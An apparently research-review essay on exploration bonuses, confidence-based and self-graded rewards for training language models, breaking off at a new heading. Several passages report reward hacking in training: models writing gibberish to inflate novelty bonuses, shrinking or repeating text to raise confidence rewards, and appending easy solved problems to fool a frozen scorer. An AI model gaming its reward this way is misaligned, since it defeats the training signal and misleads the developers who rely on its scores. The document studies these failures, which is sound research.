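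In their example there are only two possible answers, and the starting model gives the better one a tiny probability. If β, the price of drifting from the starting model, is small enough, there is a fixed chance that every policy stays well short of the best one throughout the first

½ × exp(1 / (8β))

comparisons. At β = 0.01 this is about 134,000 comparisons, and at β = 0.005 it is about 36 billion. The rater is not at fault, because the better answer never comes up for comparison.

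Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the training loss. In each round the current policy writes one answer, the starting model writes the other, and a rater chooses. Training then minimises

preference loss + α × sum of log π(y) over the starting model's answers y

The second term falls as the policy makes the starting model's answers less likely, which moves probability towards answers the starting model would rarely give. The preference loss limits this, since it rises if the policy stops giving answers that raters clearly favour.

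XPO follows a standard principle in reinforcement learning, optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner assumes an untested option is as good as the evidence so far allows. It gains if the option is good, and otherwise the feedback corrects its estimate. Under Xie and colleagues' assumptions, the number of comparisons XPO needs does not contain the exponential above.

The experiments are much weaker evidence than the proof. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a preference model in place of human raters. After three rounds, XPO scored 29.35% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.33% for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change either result by three or four points, so the entire improvement could be due to chance.

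It is also easy to write a bonus that looks optimistic but isn't. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examined a formula behind two similar methods that appeared at about the same time as XPO. The bonus inflates the reward model to raise the best value any policy could achieve after subtracting the KL penalty. They prove that, with the usual KL penalty, training leads to the same set of policies with or without this bonus.

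The penalty causes this problem because it keeps the best policy close to the starting model, so the inflated reward goes mostly to answers that the starting model already gives often. With some other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy back to the starting model. Li and colleagues instead make the bonus depend on how rarely the starting model would produce an answer. Their best version did better than XPO and the two methods they had criticised, and it sampled more of the answers that the starting model considered unlikely.

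### Paying for surprising text

RLHF tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, and curiosity can also counteract this. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) added a bonus modelled on ICM. A small network predicts how the next token will change the model's internal representation of the text, and the prediction error is the bonus. The method, CD-RLHF, gives this bonus only when the model picks a token other than its most probable one, which happens about 20% of the time.

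The experiments added a curiosity bonus to RLHF for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on two tasks: summarising posts and following instructions. Measures of diversity improved by 6% to 18% on average over ordinary RLHF, depending on the model and task, with similar reward-model scores. For one model's summaries, ordinary RLHF reduced the proportion of distinct word sequences from 0.40 to 0.21. With the bonus, the proportion was 0.28, recovering a little over a third of the loss. Giving the bonus on every token did not increase diversity further, and it lowered the reward-model score from 0.95 to 0.88.

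Nobody supplied new comparisons during this training, so the bonus did not help people find anything. It made the model's answers more varied under a fixed reward model. The same reward model then graded the results, so its steady scores are weak evidence that quality held steady. Somewhat reassuringly, GPT-4 rated all four models higher than their ordinary RLHF versions on MT-Bench, a separate set of questions.

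Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, applied curiosity to maths problems with verifiable reward. They first tried counting, by sorting solutions into cells according to a numerical summary of each text. Most solutions fell into the same few cells, so the counts could not tell one line of reasoning from another. They turned to the model's surprise at its own answer:

B = −(average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

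total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the checker's reward, α scales the bonus, κ sets a cap on it and ω shrinks during training. Suppose r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with κ = 3 and α = ω = 1. A correct answer earns 1.1 if the model was sure of it (B = 0.1) and 1.33 if it surprised the model (B = 0.8). A wrong answer earns −0.9 and −0.67 in the same two cases. The total reward is therefore highest for surprising correct answers and lowest for confident wrong ones.

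A second version uses PPO's network for estimating future reward. Dai and colleagues gave it several output heads, trained each on a different sample of the data, and used the disagreement between them as the bonus. Overall, CDE scored about 3 points higher than standard training on AIME, a maths competition. It also reduced what they call calibration collapse, in which the model's confidence no longer reflects whether its answers are right.

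### Novelty through nonsense

Yang and colleagues object that under both CDE and CD-RLHF, a language model can inflate its novelty score by writing gibberish. A string of tokens that each had a probability of one in a thousand gives B = 6.9, while a fluent answer with typical token probabilities of 75% gives B = 0.29. This is the noisy television problem again, except that the learner produces the noise itself. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, a learner has to get past the skull and find a key to see something new.

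CDE's cap deals with much of the problem. In the example above, a wrong answer cannot receive more than −0.67, however bizarre it is. CD-RLHF has no such cap and relies on a small bonus weight and on the reward model to give nonsense low scores.

A stricter repair pays for novelty only when the answer is right. In Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, a correct answer earns

bonus = 1 − (its similarity to the most similar other answer to the same problem)

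and a wrong one earns nothing extra. They add the bonus after GRPO has compared the answers in a group. A group of all-correct answers would normally teach the model nothing, but now it favours the less familiar solutions. Across six maths benchmarks, this bonus raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1%. The share of problems that it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 70.6%, so the model also had more ways of reaching a correct answer.

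This repair needs a checker that works on strange answers as well as ordinary ones. For a short story or a counselling session, the only substitute for such a checker is usually a reward model, and reward models do worst on strange answers.

### Turning curiosity into caution

A novelty bonus works against the KL penalty because it rewards the policy for drifting towards answers that the reward model may misjudge, which the penalty discourages. This makes over-optimisation more likely. A large prediction error can mean that there is something to learn from an answer, but it also means that the answer's score is less reliable.

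Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, kept the prediction error and reversed its sign. They applied this to best-of-n sampling:

1. The language model writes ordinary answers to a set of training questions.
2. A small predictor network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activity as it processes those answers.
3. For each new candidate, the predictor's error becomes a penalty:

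cautious score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error

The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on questions with known answers, so true accuracy could be measured. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy with 512 samples.

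| Answer chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from heavy sampling. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and taking the most typical answer worked best, which suggests the model's scores had become very misleading.

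Results depend on what the predictor imitates and how large it is. When Yu and colleagues had it imitate a random network, as in RND, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples was 74.9%. When it imitated the reward model, with the same penalty weight, accuracy was 81.0%. Larger predictors that imitated the reward model more closely did slightly worse, apparently because they had also become good at predicting unusual answers.

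The penalty measures unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to being wrong. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the expected format rose from 976th to first. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from preferring the usual format. The penalty would also lower the rank of an excellent answer unlike anything in the training set.

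### Is another label coming?

Whether to give uncertainty a bonus or a penalty depends mostly on whether anyone will check the answer afterwards. Suppose a reward model scores a familiar answer at 0.6, give or take 0.1, and an unfamiliar one at 0.5, give or take 0.3. An optimistic learner adds the uncertainty to each score, gets 0.7 and 0.8, and tries the unfamiliar answer. A cautious learner subtracts it, gets 0.5 and 0.2, and stays with the familiar answer.

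If a person is about to compare two answers, optimism about uncertain rewards is the better choice. At worst, it wastes one comparison, which corrects the reward model's overestimate. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) builds its algorithm this way, adding an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and collecting a new preference label in every round. If the reward model is fixed, caution is safer because nothing corrects an overestimate. The policy keeps training on it, or best-of-n sampling finds it more reliably as it draws more answers.

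Real training often falls in between, as in XPO's experiment, which had three rounds of labelling with a lot of optimisation between them. It would then make sense to be optimistic when choosing answers to show raters and cautious when choosing the model to release, since no rater will check that model's answers before users see them. RUNE partly does this by shrinking its bonus, so that the robot ends its training almost entirely on the average score. CD-RLHF is harder to reconcile with this approach, because it rewards novelty without updating the reward model. CDE and ExTra avoid the conflict between optimism and caution because they use an answer key, which is as reliable for unusual solutions as for common ones.

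New labels also help only if the rater can see what is wrong. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, and a novel argument is probably harder to check than a familiar one. RUNE would not detect this kind of error. Its reward models all learn from the same comparisons, so if people consistently approve of a mistake, the models learn to give it similarly high rewards and the bonus for exploring it disappears.

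## Can a language model improve by rewarding its own confidence?

CDE gave a language model extra reward for correct answers to which it had assigned a low probability. In 2025, several research groups instead rewarded a model for being confident in its answers, without checking them against an answer key. If this works, a model could train on any question, including unsolved ones. It might work because researchers had already observed that language models tend to be less confident on problems they can't solve.

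### Three measures of confidence

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, measured how far these probabilities are from an even spread. Their method, Intuitor, uses this "self-certainty" as its only reward:

self-certainty = average of KL(U ‖ p) over the answer's tokens

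Here p stands for the model's probabilities for the next token, and U gives every token the same probability. A method called RENT, from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, uses entropy instead:

entropy reward = −(average of H(p) over the answer's tokens)

A vocabulary of only four tokens is enough to compare the two:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy reward |
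|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |

The entropy reward and self-certainty both rise as the model becomes more confident. The entropy reward cannot exceed zero, but self-certainty keeps growing as unlikely tokens become less likely.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's confidence by how much its answers agree. The model answers each question 64 times, and an answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. This requires short final answers that a program can compare, so it suits maths problems but not essays. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, without seeing the correct answers.

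### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 maths problems with three different rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy on two maths tests and two programming tests.

| Test | Before training | Answer key | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
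| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (programming) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |

After training only on maths, the model rewarded for self-certainty scored nearly as high in maths as the one rewarded for matching the answer key, and higher in programming. Its advantage on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, did not last at larger sizes. With 7 billion parameters, the model scored 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with the answer key. With 14 billion, the scores were 30.0% and 29.6%.

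TTRL raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal et al., 2025), models trained with an entropy reward and no labels matched or beat models trained by standard methods on 60,000 labelled examples.

Some of these gains come from more coherent output. Intuitor raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%. The model is very unlikely to have learned school arithmetic in one short run. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and afterwards it wrote coherent solutions.

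Prabhudesai and colleagues checked for this by training the same models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was in the right format. On AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.0% before training, 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with RENT. But that test has only 30 problems, and the model had trained on all of them. On GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate training and test problems, RENT and the format reward finished within one percentage point of each other for five of the six models. The sixth, a Mistral model, reached 49.2% with RENT and 39.3% with the format reward.

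### How the most common answer takes over

A majority vote contains no information about which answer is right, so what does training on it do? Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a majority vote, r is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for every other. The exponential is therefore e^(1/β) for the most common answer and 1 for the rest. If p is that answer's share of the model's answers before a round of training, its share after a fully optimised round is

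p′ = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each round multiplies the answer's odds by e^(1/β). Suppose a model gives 42 as its answer 40% of the time and 17 as its answer 35% of the time, and the other 25% of its answers are scattered. With β = 1, and with each round starting from the policy that the last one produced, the shares are:

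| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| 17 | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |

The calculation is the same whether or not 42 is correct. If it is, the model has become much more reliable on this problem, but if the answer is 17, the model has nearly stopped giving it. This process, called sharpening, doesn't favour better reasoning either, because it raises the probability of every solution that ends in 42 by the same factor, whether or not its steps are sound.

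Keeping the KL penalty tied to the original model would stop the process after one round, at 64%. But the penalty coefficient β is usually far too small for this to help. At β = 0.005, one round multiplies the odds by e²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶.

In the March 2026 study that contains this derivation, He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% if the most common answer never changes and every update makes some progress. They checked this on four maths problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 sampled answers per update. The most common answer stayed the same in all four cases, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to above 98% after 50 updates. They also sketch a similar argument for rewards based on entropy and on the probability of the whole answer. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because an answer can have high self-certainty even if the model is unlikely to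 give it.

Sharpening should therefore help where common answers are usually right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and found that the most frequent answers were mostly correct and the rarest were mostly wrong. Answers of intermediate frequency could be right or wrong, and they were a major source of false reward.

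### Better than the vote it learned from

If training only taught a model to give its first majority answer to each problem, the trained model could at best match the starting model's majority vote. He et al. found that TTRL exceeded this limit. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% accuracy on competition problems, while the starting model's majority vote over 1,024 answers scored 50.8% on the same problems.

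Zuo and colleagues call their explanation the "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME, the majority answer, which served as the label, was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the label was wrong, the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match it and correctly scored 0.

I think this explains less of the improvement than it seems to. If the label is wrong, every answer that scores 1 is wrong and any correct answer scores 0, so training on that problem still pushes the model towards a mistake. The improvement must come from problems where the label is right, and from whatever carries over between problems.

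He and colleagues observed such carry-over. They trained a model on six problems, one at a time, for which the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. However, training directly on either of those two problems had also corrected the model's answer to it, so the model's confidence was already a good guide there. The experiment shows that practice on wrong answers can help on other problems, but not how often it does.

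### The rise and the fall

He and colleagues then trained for longer and on more data, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority voting matched and sometimes beat training on the answer key. After that, the reward kept rising while accuracy on three competition tests fell.

Experiments tested five confidence rewards while varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every combination. With majority voting, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data, even under the most stable settings found.

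The rewards failed in different ways:

- The probability of the whole answer led to very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12, while one of 200 tokens has less than one in a billion.
- Rewards that average confidence over tokens, including the entropy reward, led to repetition. Take 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.40 and add 100 tokens of repeated text with an average of 0.02. The average drops to 0.21, and the reward goes up with no change to the solution.
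- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly, without either of these obvious signs.

Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in the entropy reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on it printed a single character over and over, whatever the prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on it at first did about as well as one trained on self-certainty, but its performance then declined steadily while the other model's stayed about the same.

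Zhao and colleagues also tested self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to append an easy, already solved problem to each answer, which raised the average confidence score, and accuracy collapsed. In the same experiment, this did not happen when the model being trained scored its own answers. But scoring with the current model does not reliably prevent such behavior. When Zhao and colleagues moved to a 7-billion-parameter model with their original settings, it began solving unrelated extra problems from the start, and they had to simplify the prompt and cut the learning rate.

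Intuitor's good results are consistent with the later collapse, because its main experiments may have ended while accuracy was still rising. With 128 problems per update, one pass through its 7,500 training problems takes only about 59 updates.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) had already reported gains followed by decline across several confidence rewards. It attributes the decline to a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence, during which the model's reasoning becomes shallow. It also concludes that starting entropy is critical, because blending the weights of a high-entropy base model with those of a low-entropy, instruction-trained model changed how much the reward helped. He et al. doubt that entropy is the underlying cause, because the base models in their comparison started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but did worse and collapsed sooner.

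*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of the cause. Training on majority labels again improved a model and then made it collapse. The labels' accuracy fell steadily before the collapse, so each round of training produced worse labels for the next. Training became stable when the researchers masked the wrong labels. However, a model's confidence isn't enough to identify which labels are wrong.

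### Three changes in 25 problems

To see what happens on single problems, He and colleagues picked 25 at random from MATH500 and trained a fresh copy of the model on each for 100 passes, with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the reward. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident, but whether its answer was right did not change.

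The model seems to improve when its most confident sample is usually correct, and to get worse when it isn't. On the two problems that improved, the model's most likely answer was wrong at first, but its most confident sample was mostly right, and training moved the model towards that sample. On the problem that got worse, the most confident sample kept alternating between right and wrong.

The number of problems a model trains on together can affect whether it collapses. When He and colleagues ran majority voting for 600 updates, accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs on 32 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same result each time. They also built a set of 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong, and training on it still raised accuracy on separate competition tests.

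Their explanation is that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. GRPO may also help, since a group of identical answers produces no update. Once the model always gives the same answer to each of the 32 problems, further training changes it little.

Small training sets probably account for much of TTRL's success. Zuo and colleagues trained on each benchmark separately, and none had more than about 500 problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 40 competition problems caused no collapse, while performance in a run on 17,000 problems with the same batch size rose and then fell as usual.

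### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. call the eventual collapse "inevitable" and a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. Their experiments support a strong claim, but I don't think they show that collapse is inevitable or fundamental.

The theorem assumes that the most common answer to each problem never changes, so it doesn't predict a collapse in accuracy. The model would end up giving its first majority answer every time, and its accuracy on the training problems would equal that of the original majority vote, which is usually higher than the model's starting accuracy. Accuracy can fall towards zero only if the majority answer changes on problems where it was right. The falling label accuracy in *When Self-Belief Misleads* suggests that this happens. Training on one problem changes the answers to others. The derivation leaves out this effect, so it also cannot account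 for TTRL beating the original vote.

The case that collapse is inevitable therefore rests on the experiments, which have some exceptions. Self-certainty did not collapse in several tests that varied its settings, though it did not improve the model much either. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout. The default runs also had no KL penalty. Adding one at β = 0.005 made little difference to majority voting, which is unsurprising if one round at this strength can multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰. A penalty strong enough to stop the sharpening would presumably stop most of the early gains too.

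All the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Within that range, greater size did not delay collapse. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters collapsed sooner than one with 1.7 billion, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama collapsed about 40 updates before its 3-billion-parameter version. Larger models might start with more reliable confidence, which would delay collapse, or they might learn to exploit the reward faster. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger at the scale of a commercial system.

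This outcome would be more fairly described as usual than inevitable for small models that train for a long time on thousands of problems. Researchers are still trying to avoid it. For example, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between answers and uses that feedback only selectively. He and colleagues had more lasting success when the model checked its answers to arithmetic puzzles instead of measuring its confidence in them.

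### Collapse as a measurement

A model that collapses late might be a good candidate for ordinary training on an answer key. To test this on seven models from three families, He and colleagues recorded the update at which fewer than 1% of each model's majority-vote rewards were correct. This collapse point ranged from update 14 to update 195. Models that collapsed later gained more from training on the answer key. The collapse point predicted these gains better than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and finding it took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would have needed.

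The correlation is based on only seven models, three of which collapsed within nine updates of each other. The measurement saves computation but still needs correct answers, although He and colleagues say it doesn't. They define reward accuracy as agreement with the true reward, and calculating the true reward requires an answer key.

### Gains from random rewards

Confidence rewards look less impressive if random rewards can do nearly as well. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The result comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), which also reported gains from rewarding format alone and even from rewarding wrong answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's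 gain disappeared on AIME 2025 problems.

One of the review's three competing explanations is clipping, which limits how far a PPO or GRPO update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. Clipping can therefore restrict rare tokens more than common ones, so random updates may not cancel out. Shao and colleagues think this amplified the Qwen model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

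Another explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained it on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and wrong ones produced small, unstable gains or none. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that false rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

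The third explanation is the strength of the starting model. Its supporters argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that its own experiments aren't contaminated, because its training problems don't appear in the sources listed for the Qwen model. This only partly addresses contamination, since memorised test problems could inflate the scores whichever problems the experiments used for training.

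*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests how a reward that carries no information can still affect a model. It describes training an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem. If an instruction makes a model write something like mathematics, even random rewards can make it more likely to do so.

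Do confidence rewards add anything beyond this? Two of the studies included random rewards as a control. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, they badly damaged the 3-billion-parameter model that Intuitor had improved. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several rewards on one 7-billion-parameter model, and these are its average scores over five benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
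| None (starting model) | 50.2% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Correct format only | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 55.9% |
| Entropy | 57.7% |

Training with random reward and with format reward also produced nearly the same score on each benchmark. This model seems to have learned little more from random reward than how to present its answers. Confidence rewards produced roughly two to three times the gain from random reward, so confidence does carry some information about which answers are right.

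Memorised test problems can't explain all of the improvement either. Intuitor raised an OLMo model, whose training data are public, from 30.2% to 37.2% on maths problems, almost exactly as much as training with the answer key did. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text with the test material removed. About ten updates on a single unlabelled problem then improved its maths, logic and programming. So little training is very unlikely to have taught the model new mathematics, and seems instead to have helped it use what it already had. Reducing entropy beyond a certain point may harm reasoning, according to an earlier version of the paper.

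The gains also shrink as problems get harder. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest. Similarly, Intuitor could not raise an untuned Llama model's accuracy from near zero, because a model that is almost never right has few correct answers to become more confident in.

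Outside maths, confidence can be a poor guide to quality, even for a capable model. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that in creative writing, rewarding confidence pushes a model towards common, formulaic text. A model tends to be more confident when the next word is easy to predict, as it is in a cliché.

### Asking other models

One model may confidently give a wrong answer that another rarely gives. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in RLER, a method in which several models train together and vote on each other's answers.

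They first worked out how much damage a wrong majority does. If the majority answer is wrong, the fraction of incorrect rewards is

majority answer's share + correct answer's share

because the first group wrongly scores 1 and the second wrongly scores 0. In the earlier example, with 42 at 40% and the correct answer, 17, at 35%, three quarters of the rewards are wrong. A softer rule gives each answer its own share as the reward, so 42 earns 0.40 and 17 earns 0.35. The average error then falls from 0.75 to about 0.4, though 42 still earns more.

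In controlled experiments on arithmetic, Tan and colleagues added different kinds of errors to otherwise accurate rewards. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Errors that followed the model's own confidence also reinforced its mistakes. Majority voting has both problems, because it rewards a wrong answer when the model gives that answer most often.

RLER averages the answer shares of all the models and combines the hard and soft rules:

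reward = (1 − α) × average share + α × (1 for the top answer, 0 for others)

The weight α rises with the group's confidence. Suppose three models give 42 in 80%, 10% and 20% of their answers, and 17 in 20%, 60% and 50%. The first model alone would have trained itself towards 42, but the averages are 37% for 42 and 43% for 17, so the group picks 17. With α = 0.43, an answer of 17 earns 0.68 and an answer of 42 earns 0.21. The method also uses disagreement between the models to choose which answers to train on, and merges the models into one at the end.

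RLER outperformed the best single-model method by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training with verifiable reward, a small gap for a method without an answer key. But part of each model's reward now comes from outside, from the other models. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes, because averaging can't correct a mistake they all share. Merging usually requires models with the same architecture, which probably limits how different they can be.

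Training on confidence may still be useful before training on an answer key, which can correct mistakes that the models share. Zhao and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on self-certainty for one pass and then on the answer key for another. It reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the answer key. Averaging the two signals during a single pass gave 63.2%, no better than the key alone. The gain from training in sequence is only 14 problems out of 500, so it may not replicate. But the order makes sense, because training on confidence first teaches the model to write clear, consistent solutions, so more of them are correct and earn reward when training switches to the answer key.

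## Can a model serve as the judge of its own answers?

A confidence reward uses the probabilities a model assigns while it writes. A model can also grade its finished answer, which might reveal mistakes that those probabilities don't reflect. People often find it easier to spot a flaw in a proof than to write the proof. If language models are also better at checking answers than at producing them, their own grades could replace an answer key or a human rater.

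### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this premise into a measurable quantity, the generation–verification gap. A model answers each question many times, grades every answer and discards those with low grades. Then

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and, when it grades its own answers, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32% + 18% = 50% of its answers, and 64% of those are correct, so the gap between its filtered and original accuracy is 24 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides this gap by the original error rate, giving 24/60, or 40%. With this kind of filter, the gap is positive whenever the model accepts a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones, however lenient it is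 overall.

Comparing how often a model judges correctly with how often it writes correctly can mislead, because a yes-or-no question is much easier to get right by luck. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a sentence using a given set of words, then to say whether the sentence used them all correctly. The smallest model wrote acceptable sentences 27% of the time and judged them correctly 42% of the time. For the largest, the figures were 60% and 66%. Pang and colleagues conclude that judging is easier than writing, but a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 73% of the time on the smallest model's sentences. Only the largest model did better than giving the same verdict every time. Even so, training on self-evaluation raised accuracy on a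 set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.2% to 37.1%, so the grades there must have contained some useful information.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question. On maths problems, medium and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned before grading, and the relative gap grew with pre-training computation. Some small models had no gap under nearly every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. When one model graded another's answers, the gap was wider if the grader was stronger. It narrowed if the model writing the answers was stronger, because its mistakes were harder to detect.

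Two other tasks show where the premise fails. The table gives accuracy and the gap in percentage points for three Qwen2 models.

| Parameters | Factual questions: accuracy, gap | 4×4 sudoku: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9%, 0.0 | 0.6%, 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1%, 0.8 | 2.1%, −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5%, 0.3 | 8.8%, 17.0 |

A model that never learned a fact cannot recognise the right answer, so grading its own answers adds almost nothing on factual questions. Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, since checking only requires looking for repeated numbers. Yet only the largest models could check solutions well enough to benefit. The benefit of self-grading therefore depends on what a particular model can check, and the task's theoretical difficulty is a poor guide to that.

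The gap also shrinks when models train on their own answers. When four Qwen1.5 models trained repeatedly on the school maths answers they had accepted, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. The models became more likely to find a correct answer when allowed a few attempts, but less likely when allowed many. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so stopped giving them. Combining grading methods helped somewhat by widening the gap. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the gap was 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three methods alone and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

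### Self-rewarding loops

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built the best-known version of this idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on a small set of human-written conversations and examples of grading. Each round then went as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model grades every answer out of five, following written criteria.
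3. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers form a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model both answers and grades in the next round.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% over three successive versions, while its answers more than doubled in length. The benchmark uses an AI judge, and such judges tend to favour long answers, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

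The loop trains the model's answers but does not directly train its grading. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added a third role, in which the model compares two of its own gradings of the same answer and picks the better one. The model then also trains on those choices. With an added rule against favouring long answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length. But the third role would not correct a mistake that the model makes in all three roles.

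Two larger systems let the model judge its own work, but people or automatic checks helped to set its standards. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) uses written rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers on tasks with no automatic check. The model also keeps training as a judge on tasks that can be checked automatically, which is meant to improve its judgement on the rest. In DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a verifier learned from experts' scores to grade mathematical proofs, and a further check tests whether the flaws it reports are real. The model that writes the proofs also assesses its own work, and earns reward for doing so accurately.

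### Checking arithmetic puzzles

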